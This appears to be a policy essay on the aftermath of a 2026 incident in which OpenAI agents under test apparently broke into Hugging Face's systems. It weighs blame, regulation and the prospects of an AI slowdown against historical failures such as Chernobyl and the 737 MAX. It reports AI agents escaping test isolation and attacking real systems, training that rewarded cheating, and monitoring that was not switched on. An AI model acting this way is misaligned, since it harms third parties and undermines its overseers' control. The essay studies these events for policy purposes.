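People drew very different conclusions from the break-in, partly because they wanted different remedies. California blames OpenAI, arguing that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta attributes this to a culture that put growth before safety.

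OpenAI's own findings offer some support for this view. OpenAI already had a system for monitoring its models' reasoning but had not switched it on for these tests. It says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, though this estimate is probably optimistic because OpenAI had improved its monitoring knowing how the attack unfolded. It also found that models in a similar test were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and controls used in ChatGPT.

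Many safety researchers see the attack as a warning about all frontier AI. They use the term "warning shot" for an incident that falls short of catastrophe but makes larger future dangers vivid to the public and governments. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, said the attack showed that society did not know how to build more powerful agents safely. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Planned Obsolescence), called it a major warning shot that might be the last. An unnamed OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening inside the company "for a while".

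OpenAI also calls the attack a warning shot for the world. When California sued, the company complained that the state was singling it out for a problem every major lab had identified. OpenAI would benefit from sharing the blame, but its claim has some support. The company found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating, and for at least a decade, developers have seen AI systems exploit weaknesses in tests.

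Other critics focus on weak oversight. Peter Wallich, who used to work for the UK AI Security Institute, called existing regulation "fundamentally limited" because most of it does not cover what companies do with models internally. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, used to audit nuclear plant systems, which often have no physical connection to the internet. She did not consider OpenAI's test environment truly sealed because it was connected to a service that could download software. If Khlaaf is right, regulators could have required better isolation without first settling whether AI models have dangerous goals.

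Some people suspected that talk of rogue AI was partly publicity. Kahn and Forlini point out that a company admitting its model hacked someone is also subtly boasting about the model's capabilities. Williams thought OpenAI's description of its test environment as "highly isolated" was either an excuse or marketing. Before the attack, David Sacks, formerly Trump's main AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of using fear to get rules that would keep out smaller competitors. Bonta also dismisses "science fiction fantasies", but he does so to argue for holding OpenAI responsible. Scepticism about rogue AI can therefore support either less regulation or stricter enforcement against one company.

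Hugging Face did not ask for new rules. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. He argued that defenders need unrestricted open models and that no single company could solve AI safety by working in secret. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so his argument also serves the company's interests.

The best-supported explanation is that both OpenAI's mistakes and a problem shared by other companies contributed. Several companies' models have attacked real systems during tests, which suggests that the ability and tendency to do so are common. But people also made mistakes in these incidents, such as OpenAI's failure to have monitors in place and someone accidentally giving Anthropic's models internet access. When several companies make avoidable mistakes with similar technology, punishing only the one whose mistake caused the most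 damage gives the others too little reason to improve. A minimum standard for isolating and monitoring tests would address the shared problem without assuming that every company was equally careless.

### Did AI development slow?

OpenAI slowed some of its own work. Immediately after the attack, it stopped using its most advanced models in its research systems for tasks that let them run code or use tools with internet access. It later paused one stage of training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold on August 26. Smaller training runs and product work continued.

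The attack was only one reason for the slowdown. On August 7 OpenAI decided that its upcoming model, Astra, might be good enough at hacking to count as a critical risk under the company's own rules. Astra had taken no part in the attack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this could be the first time a leading lab had committed to slowing a model's release because of cyber risk. OpenAI might have delayed Astra even without the attack, although the attack made the danger harder to dismiss.

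Anthropic did not follow, saying in August that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. In February it had weakened an earlier promise to stop training models it could not control. The leading companies signed a letter called Pacing the Frontier, but Axios observed that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Freedman expected the length of any delay to depend on both competition and how hard it was to check that a model was safe.

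By December OpenAI had released a version of Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, to the public, so the delay lasted months at most. The other leading companies kept developing new models. Less than five months have passed since the attack, which is too early to rule out a later slowdown across the industry, since a court could still order a halt or Congress could pass a strict law.

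## What do the precedents predict for a larger frontier AI incident?

The precedents suggest that a larger incident would probably bring new rules for every frontier AI company. They give much weaker evidence that AI development would slow for years. Whether the company responsible survived would depend mainly on its finances and on how easily its customers could go elsewhere.

### Eighteen cases in one table

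The table records six features and five outcomes for each earlier failure. A cause is "own" if it was particular to one company and "shared" if others used the same technology or practice. A regulator counts only if it had real power over the product before the failure, and a proposal counts only if someone had worked it out by then. New rules count if at least one national or state government applied them to every company. Withdrawing a single product doesn't count as firm exit. A question mark means the evidence is inconclusive.

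| Case | Harm | Cause | Hidden? | Easy to replace? | Regulator? | Proposal ready? | Firm exit | Rivals | New rules for all | Slowdown | Self-regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | 105 deaths | Own | No | Yes | Weak | Yes | No | ? | Yes | ? | No |
| Comet, 1954 | 56 deaths | Shared | No | Yes | Yes | ? | No | Gained | Yes | No | No |
| Thalidomide, 1961 | About 10,000 children | Both | ? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | ? | Yes | Yes | No |
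| Three Mile Island, 1979 | No clear deaths | Both | ? | No | Yes | ? | No | Lost | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| DC-10, 1979 | 273 deaths | Both | ? | Partly | Yes | ? | No | Little change | ? | No | No |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | About 30 early deaths, later toll disputed | Own | Yes | No | ? | ? | No | Lost | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gelsinger, 1999 | 1 death | Both | Yes | No customers | Yes | No | Partly | Lost | Yes | Partly | No |
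| Vioxx, 2004 | Heart attacks and strokes | Shared | ? | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Gained, then lost | Yes | One drug class | No |
| TGN1412, 2006 | 6 injured | Shared | No | No customers | Yes | No | Yes | ? | Yes | ? | No |
| Mt. Gox, 2014 | Nearly $500 million | Own | Partly | Yes | No | No | Yes | Mixed | Yes | Temporary | No |
| Uber, 2018 | 1 death | Own | No | No customers | Weak | No | Yes | Mixed | No | No | No |
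| 737 MAX, 2018–19 | 346 deaths | Own | Yes | No | Yes | ? | No | Gained | Yes | No | No |
| Terra, 2022 | About $40 billion | Shared | ? | Yes | Weak | Partly | Yes | Mixed | Yes | Temporary | No |
| FTX, 2022 | At least $8 billion | Own | Yes | Yes | Weak | Yes | Yes | Lost | Partly | Temporary | No |
| Cruise, 2023 | 1 injured | Own | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Gained | Yes | No | No |
| Chatbot deaths, from 2024 | Several deaths, cause disputed | Shared | ? | Yes | Weak | ? | One company | ? | Yes | No | No |
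| Grok images, 2025–26 | About 3 million images | Mostly own | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | ? | Partly | No | No |
| Hugging Face break-in, 2026 | Limited damage | Both | Disputed | ? | Weak | Partly | No | Mixed | Not yet | No | Partly |

None of the companies that left their line of business was hard to replace. Boeing and the nuclear operators, whose customers had few alternatives, all stayed. Concealment is a poorer guide to which companies leave, since Boeing stayed despite concealing information and Uber left without having done so.

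Thirteen of the eighteen failures led to rules for the whole industry, even when only one company had made the mistake, as with the Elixir and the 737 MAX. A company can therefore have to follow new rules even if the public doesn't blame it for the failure.

Only four cases show a lasting slowdown across a field, and two of those are partial. In all four, developers needed official permission to sell a drug, treat patients or run a reactor, so officials could slow the whole field by asking for more evidence. American AI companies generally don't need permission to train or release a model. Requiring permission doesn't always lead to a slowdown, though, since aircraft makers and robotaxi companies also need it and their cases show no lasting slowdown across the field.

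### Why remembered cases mislead

Eighteen cases are too few to separate the effects of six features, and writers mostly remember failures that had large consequences. Suppose 200 serious failures occurred and 20 led to new rules. If people remember all 20 but only 10 of the other 180, a table of remembered cases will show new rules after 20 of 30 failures, or 67%, when the true rate is 10%.

Some cases have been forgotten. Dinitrophenol, for example, killed and blinded people before 1937, but this did not lead Congress to act. For AI, *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) counted 9,001 incidents in public databases between January 2016 and September 2026, and the table above covers only a handful of them. A forecast for any given AI incident should therefore start from a much lower rate than 13 in 18, though a forecast for a disaster that everyone notices can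 start closer to that rate.

The cases also overlap. FTX failed during a slump that Terra had helped cause, and the 1962 drug law gave more power to an agency that the 1938 law had already strengthened. The outcomes affect one another, because a costly rule can cause both a firm exit and a slowdown. Anyone who codes a case also already knows how it ended. Thalidomide, for instance, counts as a slowdown here only if one accepts that the law that followed was a main cause of the fall in new drugs.

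The choice of cases also matters. The cases exclude Bhopal because the disaster happened in India and the evidence about rivals comes from the United States. Including Bhopal would add another example of self-regulation.

### Would a disaster stop AI research?

The most confident forecast of a slowdown comes from *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, by the pseudonymous writer lc (2022). lc expects AI research to come close to a shutdown if the public can blame one large technology company for millions of deaths. In the comments, lc predicts that the company responsible would close all its AI research and that Congress would create a body like the FDA. The post responds to people who doubt that an AI disaster would change much, since governments did not prepare seriously for the next pandemic even after COVID-19 killed millions. lc argues that people see a pandemic as a natural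 event, whereas a reactor accident gives them an industry to blame.

lc is probably right that a disaster with an identifiable culprit provokes a stronger reaction. But the post relies on Three Mile Island, and American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before that accident. One commenter agreed that a large AI disaster would lead to strict regulation but thought that small ones were likelier and would not. Rob Bensinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, called the title of lc's post too confident. He thought a disaster might delay advanced AI or bring it closer.

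One participant in these debates expected that if an AI unmistakably killed at least a million people in or near the developed world, nearly all dangerous AI work would stop for at least a month, with a probability above 75%, and gave a better than even chance that it would stop for a year. Another estimated that an event at least a tenth as deadly and shocking as the September 11 attacks would have an 85% chance of no major effect on humanity's prospects, a 12% chance of making them much worse and a 3% chance of making them much better. The two guesses are compatible because they concern disasters of very different sizes and predict different outcomes.

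Governments might instead restrict how people use AI, either generally or in one field, while companies go on training larger models. After an attack on hospitals, for example, regulators might set strict rules for medical AI and leave everything else alone. The precedents support this forecast better than they support a shutdown, since officials usually fix the weakness they have just seen. The deaths linked to chatbots led to laws about companion chatbots, and TGN1412 led to guidance on the first trials of risky drugs.

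Others fear that the response would make matters worse. A frightening display of AI's power might persuade governments and investors to spend more on it. Strict laws might restrain the most careful companies while careless ones carried on elsewhere. Commenters on *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* also worried that Congress could accidentally outlaw useful safety research, or that researchers would start treating safety as paperwork. The history of drug regulation gives some support to the commenters' fears. The 1962 rules would probably not have kept thalidomide off the market, yet they made every new drug more expensive to develop.

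### What turns an incident into a warning shot

An AI disaster can have little effect if people don't understand what happened. *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* (Elmore, 2025) describes an imaginary case in which an AI running intensive care equipment decides that patients would be better off dead and kills several thousand. News comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty update, and a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have settled on another explanation or lost interest.

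Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, argues that an event works as a warning only for people who already know what it would mean and what to do next. The arrival of ChatGPT was a warning to her because she had studied language and had not expected computers to converse so soon. Her conclusion supports her own campaigning, but it is consistent with Kingdon's account of why proposals have to be ready in advance.

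The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, quoted in a comment on Elmore's essay, adds that whether an incident counts as a "warning shot" is a matter of interpretation. When an AI misbehaves without doing much harm, some people see a narrow escape and others see proof that the danger was exaggerated. Developers patch the fault, the public gets used to such misbehavior, and the next incident seems less alarming.

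In August 2026, AI safety researchers who want an immediate halt to frontier development listed the conditions that they think a successful warning shot must meet:

- It has to happen at all.
- It has to come early enough for governments to prevent something worse.
- It must make a strong impression.
- It must be sudden, so that people don't get used to the harm gradually.
- It must surprise people enough to change their minds.
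- People must attribute it to AI, whether or not they are right.
- It must turn them against further AI development and not towards buying more AI for protection.
- Someone must have a workable response ready.

If each of the eight conditions had an independent 80% chance of holding, the probability that all eight hold would be 0.8⁸, or about 17%. The real conditions are positively correlated, since a sudden event is also more likely to be surprising, so the probability in this example would be higher.

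The researchers thought that a pandemic caused with AI's help would probably fail the test. Investigators might never establish where it came from, and doctors would be using AI to fight it. A cyberattack on infrastructure would be more likely to pass. In 2021 an attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, caused shortages and panic buying across the Southeast. A more sophisticated attack cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours in 2015, but few people outside the security world remember it. So disruption of ordinary life seems to matter more than the attacker's skill. But people might respond to a cyberattack by demanding better AI defences. The researchers concluded that there may never be a warning shot that leads to an adequate response, so governments shouldn't wait for one.

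They set a high standard, counting a response as adequate only if it effectively restrains AI development. A law as important as the 1938 drug act would be a major outcome in the table above but might not meet that standard.

Another writer objects that such disasters are the wrong comparison. Politicians could usually wait for a drug scandal or a plane crash before acting because their own lives were not at stake, whereas a sufficiently powerful AI could kill everyone, including them. On this view, nuclear weapons are the better comparison, because governments understood their destructive power before anyone had exploded one. If so, leaders might act on AI without any disaster. But the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted nuclear disarmament, failed to agree on the details and built thousands of warheads. Leaders who understand a danger may still refuse to give up a weapon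 their rival might keep.

### What AI companies expect

AI executives worry in private about a "Chernobyl moment", a deadly or ruinous disaster involving AI, according to *Accelerate like hell* (2026), an article from The Economist. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, prefers the example of the Hindenburg, a German airship that burst into flames in New Jersey in 1937, killing 36 people. He told The Guardian that a similar moment for AI was "very plausible". Tangermann, in *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event*, quotes Wooldridge's view that the fire ended the world's interest in airships. But travellers could still cross the Atlantic by ship, and soon by aeroplane, whereas businesses that rely on AI would find it harder to replace the whole technology.

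*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have also been planning for a revolt by voters and politicians after a catastrophe. They think a large cyberattack is the most likely cause, and many people in the industry expect a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI said its exercises do not treat any scenario as inevitable.

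The companies' planners expect Democrats in Congress to try to act quickly, and want to influence the bills lawmakers consider. Some Democrats have proposed pausing advanced AI development or banning superintelligence. A bill requiring a kill switch on advanced AI has support in both parties and from some companies, though experts doubt that anyone could turn off every AI system. Because these proposals already exist, new rules are more likely after a disaster. If the companies succeed in influencing the rules, the rules may also suit them, as the stablecoin law suited the largest American issuers.

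Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company had to file before selling shares, warns investors of a contagion effect in which a serious incident at any frontier company could cause "broad reputational damage to the AI industry, public backlash, and sweeping regulatory responses" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Companies list even unlikely risks in such documents, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely this is.

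Such filings also omit many risks. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 AI incidents with what the companies involved had told American investors before and after each one. In half the cases, the company never mentioned that type of risk. Filings covered the risk types behind 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media. A company has to disclose what might cost its investors money, and many harms to outsiders never cost investors anything. Filings therefore best cover the incidents most likely to interrupt a company's business.

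In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that Anthropic would slow its development only if the whole industry did. If other companies take the same position, a disaster at one of them is unlikely to make the rest pause voluntarily.

### How frontier AI differs from earlier industries

Several features of frontier AI affect who would take the blame and whether development would slow.

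| Feature | Where it pushes blame | Effect on a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Few makers using similar methods | Towards the industry | More likely, because rules need to reach only a few companies |
| Open-weight copies | Towards open models in general | Less likely, because nobody can recall the copies |
| Other businesses' dependence on AI | Towards one company, if its customers can switch | Less likely |
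| Military value | Towards one company, if the armed forces can switch | Less likely |
| Rivalry with China | Towards China, if a Chinese model did the harm | Less likely |

AI companies use similar methods, so it is reasonable to suspect that a fault in one company's model exists in others. But the industry also has few companies, and Lang and Stulz's research on bankruptcies suggests that this could help the ones that were not at fault.

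Open-weight models weaken the usual remedies. A developer can monitor how customers use a model on its own servers and cut off their access, but *Accelerate like hell* points out that it can't do this once people have downloaded the model. The leading Chinese companies give their models away as open weights.

Dependence on AI could protect both the firm at fault and the industry. Curi notes that a slowdown could hurt an economy that now relies heavily on building data centres. A business can usually change AI suppliers much faster than an airline can replace its aircraft, but only if another supplier has spare capacity. Ortutay describes computing power as expensive and scarce. If a large AI company suddenly had to close, its competitors might be unable to serve its customers, just as Airbus was unable to serve Boeing's.

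The American government has shown how it might treat a company it resents but needs. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the Pentagon use it for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In the same message he threatened to make Anthropic cooperate for another six months. OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon that day. Anthropic gained customers elsewhere, and within a day its Claude app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store.

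The Pentagon later labeled Anthropic a risk to its supply chain. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court largely sided with the company in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September. Although the dispute did not follow an accident, it suggests that a government seeking AI for its armed forces would rather punish one supplier than slow them all.

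Rivalry with China gives American politicians another reason not to slow AI development, because their rules would not bind Chinese companies. If a Chinese model or Chinese hackers were responsible for a disaster, Americans might blame China and call for faster development at home.

### Four possible incidents

The next table applies the precedents to four incidents that are more serious or harder to deal with than most so far. The entries are based on judgement rather than calculation.

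| Incident | Firm exit | Rivals | New rules for all | Slowdown | Self-regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI escapes a test but people contain it | Unlikely | Little change | Possible | Unlikely | Likely |
| One company's agents damage infrastructure | Possible | Mixed | Likely | Possible | Likely |
| Someone uses an open-weight model to cause mass harm | Unlikely | Closed models may gain, open ones lose | Likely, mainly for open models | Possible for open models | Difficult |
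| A company hides an incident and someone leaks it | Possible | Gain, unless they hid incidents too | Likely, mainly on reporting | Unlikely | Possible |

**A contained escape.** The closest precedent is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI faced lawsuits and a short pause, but no federal law had followed by mid-November. If Chang and Rim's experiments are a guide, a second escape at another company would push people towards blaming the industry. But if nobody was hurt, people may get used to such incidents, as Gwern predicted. Voluntary standards are the most likely result because companies can announce them within weeks.

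**Damage to infrastructure.** Suppose agents belonging to one American company cut off electricity in several states for days. The government would probably first order the company to switch off the model, since its export controls had already forced Anthropic to switch off two models in June 2026. Congress would be under pressure from angry voters and would have bills to choose from. Whether the company survived would depend on the same things that separated Boeing from Cruise. A company with large profits, government contracts and customers who couldn't switch to a competitor would probably stay in business, but one that was losing money and had a capable competitor might not.

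**Mass harm through an open model.** Nobody could recall a model that thousands of people had downloaded, as the FDA did with almost all of the poisonous Elixir in 1937. Much of the moral blame would fall on the attacker, as it did after the Tylenol poisonings, but companies would face the new rules. It may also be hard to tell which company's model enabled the harm. Curi describes a hacker who allegedly used tools built on Chinese models, including DeepSeek, to steal data from tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers, then asked Anthropic's Claude Code where to sell it. Companies with closed models would have a strong argument for restricting open ones, and could gain customers if governments agreed.

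**A concealed incident.** Cruise and FTX both hid what they had done, and both soon lost their businesses. If a concealed AI incident leaked, prosecutors would have evidence against particular executives, which would make it easier to treat the failure as one company's. It would be harder to do so if the leak prompted employees at other companies to reveal similar secrets. AI companies report fewer than 2% of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues studied, although failing to report an incident is not always concealment. The leak would also give lawmakers a reason to lower the high thresholds in California's and New York's reporting laws.

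### A worked forecast

A forecast for the infrastructure scenario can be broken into steps. Let A be the probability that people blame frontier AI in general and not only the company responsible. Let R be the probability that, if they do, a government binds every American developer within three years. If people blame only the company, assume a 40% chance of such rules, because the 737 MAX and Cruise both led to them. Let S be the probability that, if people blame AI in general and the rules pass, development slows for at least three years. Then

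probability of new rules = A × R + (1 − A) × 0.4

probability of a slowdown = A × R × S

This leaves out slowdowns that begin in other ways, such as a court order or a loss of investors. All the probabilities below are invented to show how the calculation works. The middle column applies if the disaster is most like a failure of aircraft or driverless cars, and the last column applies if it is most like a nuclear accident.

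| | Mixed precedents | Aircraft and driverless cars | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: people blame AI in general | 60% | 30% | 80% |
| R: binding rules, if they do | 60% | 60% | 90% |
| S: slowdown, if both happen | 30% | 10% | 50% |
| **New rules for every developer** | **52%** | **46%** | **80%** |
| **Slowdown of at least three years** | **11%** | **2%** | **36%** |

Comparing AI to nuclear power instead of aircraft raises the probability of new rules from 46% to 80%, but it raises the probability of a slowdown twentyfold. People who expect a disaster to halt AI and people who expect it to change little may therefore agree about what happened in past cases and disagree mostly about which cases resemble AI.

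The nuclear figure is also the easiest to exaggerate. If half of the apparent effect on nuclear power would have happened anyway, S falls from 50% to 25% and the probability of a slowdown falls from 36% to 18%. Demand for AI was still growing in late 2026, which is a reason to lower that probability further.
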